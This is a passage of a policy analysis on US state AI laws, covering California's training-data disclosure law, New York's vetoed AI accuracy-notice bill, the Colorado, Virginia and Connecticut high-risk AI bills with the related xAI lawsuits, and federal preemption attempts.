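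The California Labor Federation backed AB 2013 because employers might use AI to hire people and judge their work, and it wanted workers to know what data was behind those decisions. But the final law was narrowed to generative AI, so it leaves out much of the software that only scores or ranks people.

Eight Assembly members voted against the bill in May. The Senate passed the amended version 38–0 on August 26, and the Assembly agreed to the changes 75–0, according to Transparency Coalition's *California approves Training Data Transparency Act, now on Gov. Newsom’s desk*.

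### A duty with no agency behind it

AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it or set a penalty. This weakened the law but made the bill easier to pass. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis lists it as having no fiscal effect, so it did not have to go through the appropriations committees and their suspense files. Newsom had vetoed the robotaxi bill partly because he thought the DMV could not carry it out in time. That objection did not apply to AB 2013, which gave no department a deadline and only required companies to post a document on their own websites.

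The state can still enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition Law, under which the attorney general may seek up to $2,500 per violation. Private plaintiffs can sue under that law only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, and they can win only an injunction or restitution. For example, a novelist whose books a company used for training would have to show that she was harmed by the company's failure to disclose that use, not by the training itself.

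Shen and colleagues point out that these rules can reward companies for disclosing nothing. A company that publishes no summary risks a small penalty, while an honest summary might help a copyright holder or a privacy regulator bring a much larger case against it. The bill avoided an enforcement cost in 2024, but California's Justice Department later asked for money to monitor compliance.

### What the companies published

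The disclosure requirement took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to systems released since the start of 2022. It covers free products and does not exempt small companies or models with published weights. The law lists twelve topics to disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, whether the developer bought or licensed them, when it collected the data, and whether it used synthetic (AI-generated) data.

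OpenAI posted a short document that groups its data into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. The company said collection began around 2018. Google's similarly brief statement covers all its generative services, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledges that the datasets may include copyrighted material and that some contain personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic on the list. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, also posted a summary in broad categories while suing to block the law.

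Shen and colleagues argue that none of these documents is specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data. They criticize the law more than the companies. To find out whether a model trained on her photographs, a person needs what they call membership access, a way to ask about a particular item and get a yes or no. AB 2013 requires only descriptions and sets no format, so readers cannot easily compare companies' summaries. The European Union, which has a similar rule, issued a template.

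Popular AI is a little more hopeful. An illustrator might learn from a summary which dataset to check and when the company collected it, though she will have to find the evidence elsewhere.

### AB 412: the more specific bill

AB 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, came much closer to membership access. It would have required developers to document the copyrighted works they knew they had used in training and to answer rights holders who asked about their own work.

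The Assembly passed AB 412, but the bill stalled that July in the Senate Judiciary Committee and carried over to the second year of the session. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued against it on behalf of small developers. Copyright protects a work from the moment of creation, without registration, so a dataset collected from the web can contain millions of protected items whose owners nobody has recorded.

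That is a serious practical objection, but large companies had another reason to resist. Federal law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, and their answers under AB 412 could have become evidence in infringement suits. A plaintiff learns very little from a statement like Google's that datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Legislators removed most of the detail that could hurt a company from AB 2013 before it passed, and AB 412 would have restored some of it.

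### New York's accuracy notice

In 2024, Meta's AI generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York state legislators, including Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez, both Queens Democrats. They responded with a bill on AI warnings, which they reintroduced in 2025 as A3411 in the Assembly and S934 in the Senate.

The bill's first 2025 text, included in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A3411B* (2025), required a warning "reasonably calculated to consistently apprise the user" that output may be "inaccurate and/or inappropriate". Amendments in May and June 2025 weakened the bill. According to Troutman Pepper Locke's *New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill*, the final version dropped the word "inappropriate" and the duty to remind users consistently, and cut the fine from $25,000 to $1,000. The warning also became a "notice". New York State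 Senate's *Senate Bill S934A* (2025) records that the Senate, which had already passed its own version, recalled it and made matching changes.

The Assembly passed A3411 on January 28, 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 3411* (2025), and the Senate passed it on March 9. PRIA's *New York A 3411* lists the Senate vote as 58–2.

The bill was only about 30 lines long, but it covered many organizations. It applied to any "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system, which could include a bank or shop that licensed another company's chatbot. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke thought it also applied to tools that a company used only internally. Each user who did not get the notice counted as a separate violation, so a service that left it out for a million people could in theory owe $1 billion.

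### Who asked for a veto

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta, opposed the May 2025 version. It called the requirements vague and said the definition of AI was so broad that the label would apply to "a huge swath of technologies and businesses". It also raised "major First Amendment concerns".

In August 2026 other trade groups wrote to Hochul directly. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) asked how a system that only speaks could display a notice, and warned of "alert fatigue", in which people stop noticing a warning they see too often. But CCIA quoted wording that legislators had removed more than a year earlier, including "inappropriate" and "consistently apprise". Its complaint that the bill did not make clear what counted as one violation was also out of date, because the final text counted violations by user. Its objections about audio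 and the lack of a definition of "conspicuously" were still valid.

American Fintech Council's *NY* (2026), from a group that represents financial technology companies, objected to a "one-size-fits-all notice" across very different products.

Netflix and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major film studios, also lobbied the governor on the bill, according to state disclosure records cited in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The records do not show what they asked for. They were probably concerned that a studio might count as an operator if it used generative AI to make images or offered viewers an AI feature. A notice that a fictional scene "may be inaccurate" makes little sense.

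### The veto

Hochul vetoed A3411 on November 20, 2026. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that the bill took "an inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and required notices "regardless of context". She was concerned that it would cover artistic or expressive content that nobody takes as fact, and so might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges".

Her wording resembles the fintech group's, but the phrase is common, so the match is weak evidence. Her example of artistic content fits the interests of the film companies better than those of the AI developers. The direct cost to OpenAI would have been small, since ChatGPT already carries such a notice. Grok's warning appeared only in its terms of service, so xAI would have had to change its product.

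Vanel told Campbell that he believed he had worked with the industry on language "flexible enough to accommodate different types of platforms". He hoped to reach a compromise with the governor in 2027. He said the most important thing was that he and the governor agree on the need for some disclosure, and that they could then discuss how to do it.

New York's governor can reach that kind of compromise without a veto by negotiating chapter amendments. The bill was in a batch of 61, of which Hochul signed 40 and vetoed 21. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she negotiated chapter amendments for at least five of them. She had also used such an agreement a year earlier to rewrite the state's frontier AI bill. An amendment limiting the notice to chatbots that answer factual questions would have met her main stated objection. It is not public whether anyone proposed one.

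### Which disclosures courts allow

Hochul and the trade groups were relying on the compelled speech doctrine. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech, which means the state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and states seldom succeed.

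Speech that businesses use to sell things gets less protection. Courts generally review limits on it under intermediate scrutiny, which requires a rule to directly advance a substantial interest without going much further than necessary. The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. The Court held that Ohio could require him to add that they might still owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, as long as the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate interest and is not unduly burdensome.

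Much therefore depends on which test a court chooses. These cases give a sense of where judges have drawn the line.

| Required disclosure | Court | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie counts on New York City menus | Second Circuit, 2009 | Upheld | Factual, and related to public health |
| Country of origin on meat | D.C. Circuit, 2014 | Upheld | Factual, with a long history |
| Notice about phone radiation in Berkeley shops | Ninth Circuit, 2019 | Allowed | Literally true and short |
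| Notices at California pregnancy centers | Supreme Court, 2018 | Blocked | Concerned abortion, or imposed an undue burden |
| Health warnings on San Francisco soda ads | Ninth Circuit, 2019 | Blocked | Took up a fifth of the ad |
| Cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate | Ninth Circuit, 2023 | Blocked | Scientists disagreed |
| Reports on how social media companies moderate hate speech and similar content | Ninth Circuit, 2024 | Blocked | Made companies give opinions on contested subjects |

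The Berkeley case shows that CCIA overstated the rule when it told Hochul that courts permit warning labels only when the science is "absolute and incontrovertible". But businesses have often won challenges to warnings that favor one side of an unresolved dispute or leave too little room for their own message.

### The argument against AB 2013

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, just before AB 2013 took effect. It claims that the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 a federal district judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to block the law while the case proceeds. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about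 the industry.

The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on November 18 and had not ruled ten days later. Its best precedent is the last case in the table, which another Musk company, X, won in the same court. The law in that case required platforms to report how they defined subjects like hate speech and extremism. Facts about where data came from and when a company collected it are much less likely to involve an opinion, which favors the state. In a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), Bonta argued that such disclosures help consumers choose among products and are "classic commercial speech".

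xAI's trade secret claim looks weak for now. Its rivals have published summaries without evident harm, and California says that xAI has not named a specific secret it would have to reveal. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could tell competitors what to collect.

xAI's argument is stronger when it questions the purpose of the summaries. California's lawyers say they help people judge where a system's biases might come from, but the law does not require companies to report on bias. Shen and colleagues, who want more disclosure, agree with xAI that the connection between what AB 2013 requires and what consumers need is unclear. The 2024 concessions both help and hurt the state in court. A "high-level summary" is easy to write without revealing a secret, but a vague document is harder to justify as useful to the public. The open list of topics that opponents complained about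 in May 2024 has also come up again. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

The appeal could affect much more than training data. xAI wants the court to limit *Zauderer* to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that this reasoning would call into question SB 53, New York's frontier law and ordinary disclosure rules in finance. The court could rule more narrowly, and the appeal concerns temporary relief, so a win for xAI might not settle the constitutional question. A Ninth Circuit decision would also not bind courts in New York, where legislators have their own training-data bill.

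### The argument against A3411

The case against New York's notice is weaker, at least for the chatbots that prompted it. "Outputs may be inaccurate" is a short, true statement about the product that hardly anyone in the industry disputes, and several companies already display it voluntarily. The notice is closer to a calorie count than to a warning about glyphosate, and New York is in the Second Circuit, which upheld the calorie rule.

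Hochul's concern about art has more substance. A painting or a short story cannot be inaccurate in the way a false accusation can, and a filmmaker is not making a factual claim about a product. A court might well refuse to apply the notice requirement to such work. But a challenger seeking to strike down a whole statute under the First Amendment must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh the valid ones, as the Supreme Court stressed in a 2024 case that NetChoice brought. That would have been difficult because the valid applications would have included ordinary chatbots.

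Hochul has also accepted greater constitutional risk in other bills. Washington Examiner's *New York to require 'warning labels' for social media* reports that she signed a law requiring warning labels for minors about addictive social media features. NetChoice had asked her to veto it as compelled speech. Whether social media causes harm is far more disputed than whether chatbots make mistakes. A federal district court upheld New York's requirement for a personalized-pricing notice with prescribed wording, but the challengers appealed.

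The First Amendment alone therefore does not explain the veto. Hochul had not turned against AI regulation either. Four days later she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, according to *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (Willard and Campbell, 2026). The ban affects toy makers, the social media law affects a few large platforms, and both protect children. A3411 would have protected everyone from a familiar and usually minor problem, and it gave banks, film studios and software companies a reason to complain about the bill. AB 2013 put its burden on developers and exempted several awkward cases before it reached Newsom. A3411 had lost its harshest language by the time it reached Hochul, but it still applied broadly.

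## Bills on high-risk AI in Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut

Governor Hochul vetoed A3411 partly because its short notice rule would have covered too many kinds of products. Bills on high-risk AI require much more than a notice, and they apply to any organization that uses software to help decide who gets a job, a loan, an apartment or medical care. Colorado passed the first general law of this kind in 2024 and replaced it in 2026, before it took effect. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025. Connecticut's Senate passed one in both 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on it, and the version that became law in 2026 covers such decisions only in employment.

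### What the bills require

Two Democratic state senators, Robert Rodriguez of Colorado and James Maroney of Connecticut, wrote identical bills for the 2024 session. They wanted a framework that other states or Congress could adopt, according to *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) in The Sum & Substance, a news site that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce publishes. Virginia's 2025 bill had much the same structure.

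Colorado's SB 24-205 targeted algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system disadvantages people because of their race, sex, disability or another protected trait. If a hospital chain bought software that ranks job applicants, for example, the developer had to describe the system to the hospital chain and supply the information needed to assess it, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The developer also had to publish a statement on how it managed the risk of discrimination.

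The hospital chain, as the deployer, had to adopt a risk management program, complete an impact assessment and review the system every year. It had to notify applicants if the software would be a substantial factor in its decision. A rejected applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible. Both companies had to tell the attorney general about any discrimination within 90 days of discovering it.

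Developers and deployers owed consumers a duty of reasonable care. A company that had completed the required steps, including the paperwork, would have been presumed to have met that duty unless the state proved otherwise. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

Supporters argue that a rejected applicant usually cannot tell whether software was involved. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, told a committee in 2025 that workers and consumers were already subject to AI and "don't know when it's being used", according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Opponents answer that discrimination is already illegal, whether a person or a program does it. Both points are true, but a ban on discrimination is hard to use for people who don't know how an employer reached its decision. That is a stronger reason to require notices than to require yearly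 reviews and risk programs.

### Why the opposition is wider

SB 24-205 defined a deployer as any person doing business in Colorado who used a high-risk system. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered decisions about education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Together, these provisions cover thousands of employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and colleges, far more than the few developers that a frontier AI law binds. Businesses with fewer than 50 workers were exempt from many of the duties.

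FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protections* (2025) lists lobbyists registered on Colorado's 2025 revision bill for Amazon, a teachers' union and the health services company Acentra, among others. The union and Acentra were only monitoring the bill, so the list is better evidence of how many organizations felt affected by it than of how many opposed it.

Ordinary businesses also raise objections that legislators have not anticipated. Jenifer Waller, president of the Colorado Bankers Association, told the committee that the revision's wording on fraud could require a bank to notify a customer each time its software blocked a suspicious payment. Sponsors can fix such problems with exemptions, but each exemption makes the bill less attractive to the consumer groups that asked for it. The 2024 act already treated insurers as compliant if they followed the insurance commissioner's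 rules on algorithms, and it had a similar provision for banks.

Businesses fought Colorado's 2024 act and Virginia's bill hard, even though both leave enforcement to the attorney general, so private lawsuits cannot explain their opposition. Most of Connecticut's 2026 law also leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

### Colorado passes a law that its governor doubts

Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader, introduced SB 24-205 on April 10, 2024, four weeks before the session ended. Governor Jared Polis's administration asked him to turn it into a task force, while the attorney general's office testified that the bill had too few guardrails. As the final votes approached, Governor Ned Lamont of Connecticut announced that he would veto his state's identical bill, so Rodriguez had to drop his bill or let Colorado act alone.

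The Colorado Senate passed the bill 23–11 on May 3. The House passed an amended version 41–22 on May 8, with about six Democrats opposed, and the Senate approved that version 28–7 the same day.

Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies in the 1990s, signed the bill on May 17 "with reservations". He wrote in his signing letter that the bill created a "complex compliance regime" and that a patchwork of state rules could hold back innovation. He hoped the law would push Congress to act and asked legislators to amend it before it took effect in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, had urged him to reject the bill. A few weeks later Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez himself announced that they wanted to revise the law.

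Lamont and Polis considered the same text and had similar doubts about it. Lamont threatened a veto before his House voted, and Connecticut's bill stalled. Polis signed Colorado's bill despite his objections, having made no public veto threat. The law would not take effect for 21 months, which probably made it easier to sign because companies would bear no cost until then, but the delay also gave opponents time to change it.

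### The 2025 revision and the special session

Colorado had already enacted its law, which would take effect if legislators did nothing. Business groups therefore needed a majority for any change, whereas opponents of a bill can usually win by waiting.

The first attempt, SB 318, failed in the spring of 2025. Rodriguez introduced it on April 28, nine days before the session ended. It would have delayed the most demanding duties by about a year, to 2027, and raised the small-business exemption from 50 workers to 100. No witness spoke in favor at the May 5 hearing, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). The Colorado Technology Association and the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, the bankers and two national technology groups wanted amendments, and the AFL-CIO was neutral.

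The technology association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, wanted to postpone the whole law until the end of 2026. Rodriguez had planned to offer a two-month delay. When she told him that her board did not consider his bill an improvement worth supporting, he moved to kill it, and the committee agreed 5–2. He said afterwards that "both sides were not happy with the bill". Forseth blamed the technology companies, which she said had received 90% of what they wanted but could not agree among themselves on how the state should regulate them.

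Later that day Polis and Weiser, with Denver's mayor and three of the state's Democratic members of Congress, asked legislators to delay the law until January 2027. Representative William Lindstedt then tried to pass a delay in the House. Two Democrats, Brianna Titone and Yara Zokaie, offered one amendment after another, and Titone was still discussing one of them at midnight, when the bill died. She complained that leaders in the AI sector had called legislators in alarm only after Rodriguez dropped his bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). The sector's opposition had left the stricter law in place, with its original start date.

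In August Polis called a special session, mainly to deal with a budget shortfall, and AI became its hardest subject. Representative Michael Carter, a Democrat, carried a rival bill that the industry backed. Neither side could win a majority for its bill, and negotiations collapsed on August 25. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Rodriguez then cut his bill down to a postponement so that the session could end. The new start date was June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

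### xAI and the Justice Department sue

On April 9, 2026, less than three months before Colorado's law was due to take effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court. The company, which was already challenging California's training-data law, raised six constitutional claims. It argued that the Colorado law would violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination intended to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) summarizes the complaint and reproduces the court's docket.

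The United States joined the case on xAI's side on April 24, four months after President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Its argument concerned disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. To prevent such differences, a company has to monitor its results by race and sex and adjust them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law*, the government contends that this makes the company discriminate, in violation of the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The argument would threaten much more than AI law, because federal employment law has recognized disparate impact claims for decades.

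No judge has ruled on any of this. The state did not oppose the federal government's entry into the case, and all three parties asked the court to pause the case. U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) granted that request on April 27. Weiser may not investigate or punish any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking a law while a case proceeds. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request, and it had not made it by mid-November.

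The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The parties evidently expected one, and Rodriguez introduced it four days later.

### The 2026 replacement

Rodriguez introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it 34–1 on May 7, and the House passed it 57–6 two days later. The Senate accepted the House's changes on May 12, and Polis signed the bill on May 14 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027, the date Polis and his allies had asked for a year earlier.

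| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI that makes a major decision or is a substantial factor in it | Technology that materially influences a major decision |
| Preventing discrimination | Duty of reasonable care | No such duty |
| Deployers' internal checks | Risk program, impact assessment, yearly review | None of these |
| Developers' documents | Enough for the deployer to assess the system | Intended uses, types of training data, known limits |
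| Notice | When the system is a substantial factor | When people encounter the system, and a plain explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Meaningful human review on request |
| Evidence for the state | Report discrimination within 90 days | Keep records for three years |
| Chance to fix violations | A defense for companies that find and correct them | 60 days' notice, until 2030 |

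Colorado's replacement act kept the notices and the appeal, in some respects with more detail, but dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, as the law firm DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) stresses. In 2025 technology companies had dismissed the original act as a disclosure law that did not protect consumers, a description that fits the replacement better.

The new law still covers many organizations, with no exemption for small companies or nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Business groups nevertheless let it pass almost unanimously once compliance became much cheaper, so the number of organizations a bill regulates cannot be the whole reason for opposition. Special treatment for some organizations also helped. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, lists accommodations for health care organizations, insurers, creditors, schools and makers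 of medical devices. Most of these were missing or barely developed in the 2024 act.

The law also sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers in discrimination suits under existing law, an issue on which software makers and their customers have opposite interests. It voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory acts, so a large software vendor can't use its standard contract to pass its liability to a small employer.

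It is hard to judge how much the lawsuit influenced the outcome. The replacement omits the diversity exemption that the Justice Department had attacked, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). But Polis had been asking for a rewrite for two years, and everyone was under pressure as June 30 approached. The suit may have persuaded supporters that the old law would not survive anyway. It came too late to have started the negotiations, because a bill this detailed takes longer than three weeks to write.

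The dispute has since moved to the attorney general's rules, which must be final by January 1. Weiser's office published a draft in August and a revised one in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office has offered to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw (2026) argues for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise would not bind future enforcement decisions. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

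Businesses may get much of their delay anyway, because the April court order also holds off enforcement of the new law.

### Virginia: a narrow majority and a veto

Virginia's HB 2094 had much less support in the legislature than Colorado's act. Delegate Michelle Lopes Maldonado, a Democrat, filed it in January 2025. Two House committees approved it 12–10, the House passed it 51–47, and the Senate passed an amended version 21–19. The House accepted the amendments 52–46 on February 20, according to Virginia Public Access Project's *High-risk artificial intelligence; definitions, development, deployment, and use, civil penalties* (2025). The yes votes in each chamber nearly matched its number of Democrats, and the governor, Glenn Youngkin, was a Republican.

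The Virginia bill would have made developers disclose the risks and limits of systems used for decisions on matters such as education, lending, health care and legal services. Deployers would have needed either a risk management plan or to follow one of several frameworks that industry supported, IAPP (2025) reported. Maldonado had already removed a large group of possible opponents by exempting employers. The bill did not count people acting in an employment context as consumers, according to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025).

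Business groups opposed the bill anyway. On the day of the Senate vote, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked Governor Youngkin to veto it. The Chamber argued that nobody had properly analyzed the bill's cost to smaller businesses or its possible conflicts with existing Virginia law, and that states should write new rules only where existing laws fall short.

Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24. In his veto message (Governor of Virginia, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), he called the bill "burdensome" and said it would harm job creation and investment. He wrote that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and libel already protected consumers, and that its "rigid framework" would be especially hard on startups without large legal departments. He also cited his executive order on AI, although it governed only state agencies.

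Youngkin's veto message includes no estimate of compliance costs and does not mention the exemption for employers or the option of following an industry framework. His reasons would apply to almost any general AI law. Newsom and Vermont's Phil Scott had each suggested what a more acceptable bill might contain, but Youngkin did not, so Maldonado had no proposal from him to negotiate over while he was in office. The House sustained the veto on April 2.

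In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC said it was "pleased" by the veto because the bill had so many loopholes that it would have been almost meaningless in practice. Maldonado had won her narrow majority by adding exemptions, which lost her the support of consumer groups without winning over the Chamber or the governor. Consumer groups and businesses had also both opposed privacy bills in Washington and Maine.

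Democrats won Virginia's governorship in November 2025, which removed the obvious obstacle to the general bill. But before the new governor took office, its sponsor, Maldonado, told the law firm Fisher Phillips (2025) that she would return with a narrower bill on AI in health care.

HB 797, which became law in April 2026, is a different measure by another Democrat, Delegate Cliff Hayes. The version he introduced, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026), would have given the state's technology agency a role in a new system of independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check AI products against safety standards. Legislators replaced that proposal with a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to examine whether such a system is feasible, what it would cost and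 whether the state should license the verifiers, and to report by November 1, 2026. The House passed the bill on February 16 and the Senate on March 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026).

HB 797 is narrower than HB 2094 only in that it regulates no companies. It concerns injury and property damage rather than discrimination, and it does not require that people be notified when software turns them down for a loan.

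### Connecticut: a veto threat, twice

In 2024 the Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's SB 2, Governor Lamont said he would veto it, and House leaders did not call a vote. In 2025 Maroney negotiated a last-minute deal that got a reduced version through the Senate. Lamont threatened another veto, and the House again declined to act, as Hartford Business Journal's *What are the new AI laws in Connecticut?* reports. The legislature instead made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of people without their consent and set aside money for AI education.

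Lamont, a Democrat and former cable television executive, worried that regulation would damage the state's technology sector. Democratic House leaders had little to gain by making members vote on a measure that divided business and labor if he was going to veto it. Both Connecticut bills therefore count as stalled, although the governor's opposition stopped them just as Youngkin's veto stopped Virginia's.

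The 2025 version of Connecticut's bill dealt mainly with transparency, but these lighter duties were not enough to overcome Governor Lamont's opposition. A year later, the House approved a longer bill, SB 5, by 131–17.

By then Lamont wanted the legislature to pass his own bills on children's use of social media and AI chatbots, and on a regulatory sandbox, a program that lets companies test new products under state supervision with some rules relaxed. Maroney's final text included parts of those bills. CT Mirror (2026) describes the result as a deal in which the governor tied the fate of his proposals to Maroney's. Attorney General William Tong had backed the effort since the first days of the session. The Senate passed the bill 32–4, and Lamont signed it in late May.

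Maroney gave up most of the earlier bill's high-risk AI provisions. Employers that use automated systems in decisions about workers and applicants must disclose some information about the systems, but they do not have to assess them for risk or set up internal oversight. The law does not use the term "algorithmic discrimination" (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto 2026). The employment rules apply only to systems deployed from October 2027 onward. The general framework no longer covers decisions on loans, housing, insurance and health care, which the 2024 bill had included.

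In return, the law gained provisions on frontier models, AI companions and the labelling or tracing of AI-generated content, which take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). Connecticut's attorney general alone enforces most of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The committee version of April 2 was already titled *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, which suited a governor who talked mostly about children. Legislators later added a second name that included the words "responsibility and transparency".

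Several House Republicans said the final text had addressed their concerns about small businesses. Representative Joe Hoxha said he did not want to wait for the federal government, regulators or the free market. Some of the remaining doubts were about whether the rules would work. Representative Bill Buckbee called the parts on children "more like theater" because he thought the state could do little to regulate the internet.

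Sponsors of a broad bill usually try to save it by cutting provisions. Maroney cut deeply, but he also added provisions that Governor Lamont wanted more than he disliked the rest. The reduced 2025 bill had given Lamont no reason of his own to sign it.

### California's AB 2930

In California, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who later wrote the children's chatbot bill, introduced AB 2930 in 2024 but decided that a reduced version was not worth passing. The bill would have required companies to assess automated tools for discrimination before using them in important decisions, and every year afterwards. Companies would also have had to notify the people affected and, where technically feasible, let them ask for a decision made another way.

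The Assembly passed the bill in May. In August the Senate Appropriations Committee released it from the suspense file but limited it to employment. Bauer-Kahan withdrew it at the end of the month, before the Senate could vote.

Two years later Maroney accepted almost the same limit. A bill restricted to employment still regulates nearly as many organizations, since nearly every business hires people. But it removes the objections of banks, insurers, landlords and hospitals about how they treat their customers and patients, and labor unions will work for it. Virginia's bill instead exempted employment, which gave unions little reason to fight for it and left those industries opposed. Even in California the employment part eventually passed in another form, when Newsom signed the workplace bill SB 947 in 2026.

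California will also have general rules on automated decisions, without a statute like AB 2930. The state's privacy agency wrote them under the existing privacy law, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as Colorado's. They are stronger than Colorado's in one respect, since a business must generally let people opt out of an automated decision or appeal to someone with authority to overturn it. But they apply only to companies above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in yearly revenue, and only where software substantially replaces human judgment. An employer whose recruiter properly reviews the software's ranking before rejecting an applicant would not be covered. In Colorado, the same employer would owe the applicant an explanation if the ranking had materially influenced the decision.

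## The federal attempt to override state AI laws

Congress could preempt state AI laws, ending differences like those between Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions, and much of the technology industry wants it to. The Senate rejected one attempt in July 2025, and House Republicans gave up on another that December. As of early December 2026, none of the bills proposed that year had become law. The possibility of preemption still affects state bills, because legislators must decide whether to pass a law that Congress may soon override.

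### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans put a moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but let them keep laws that made AI easier to deploy. The House passed the package 215–214 on May 22. The moratorium would have made Colorado's law on high-risk AI and California's training-data law unenforceable without setting any federal AI rules to replace them.

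The sponsors chose that package because the Senate can pass a budget bill by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to end debate. But Senate rules exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the commerce committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money. At the end of June, he and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

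eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* attributes the collapse to opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The margin exaggerates how many senators objected to preemption itself. Once Blackburn left, the moratorium was probably going to lose anyway, and Cruz himself voted to strike it.

House Republican leaders tried again in the autumn. On November 17 news broke that they were considering using the annual defense bill to override state AI laws, and Trump endorsed the idea on social media the next day, according to *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025), written for the liberal Center for American Progress. Congress passes a defense bill almost every year, so members often attach measures to it that would fail on their own. In a November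 26 letter published by Rep. Matsui's office (2025), House members told the leaders of both parties that they strongly opposed the plan.

Republicans dropped the block on state AI laws from the defense bill in early December. Senate majority leader John Thune called it "controversial" and said "both sides are kind of dug in", as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

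### What the December 2025 order can do

Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025, directing federal agencies to use several kinds of pressure against state AI laws.

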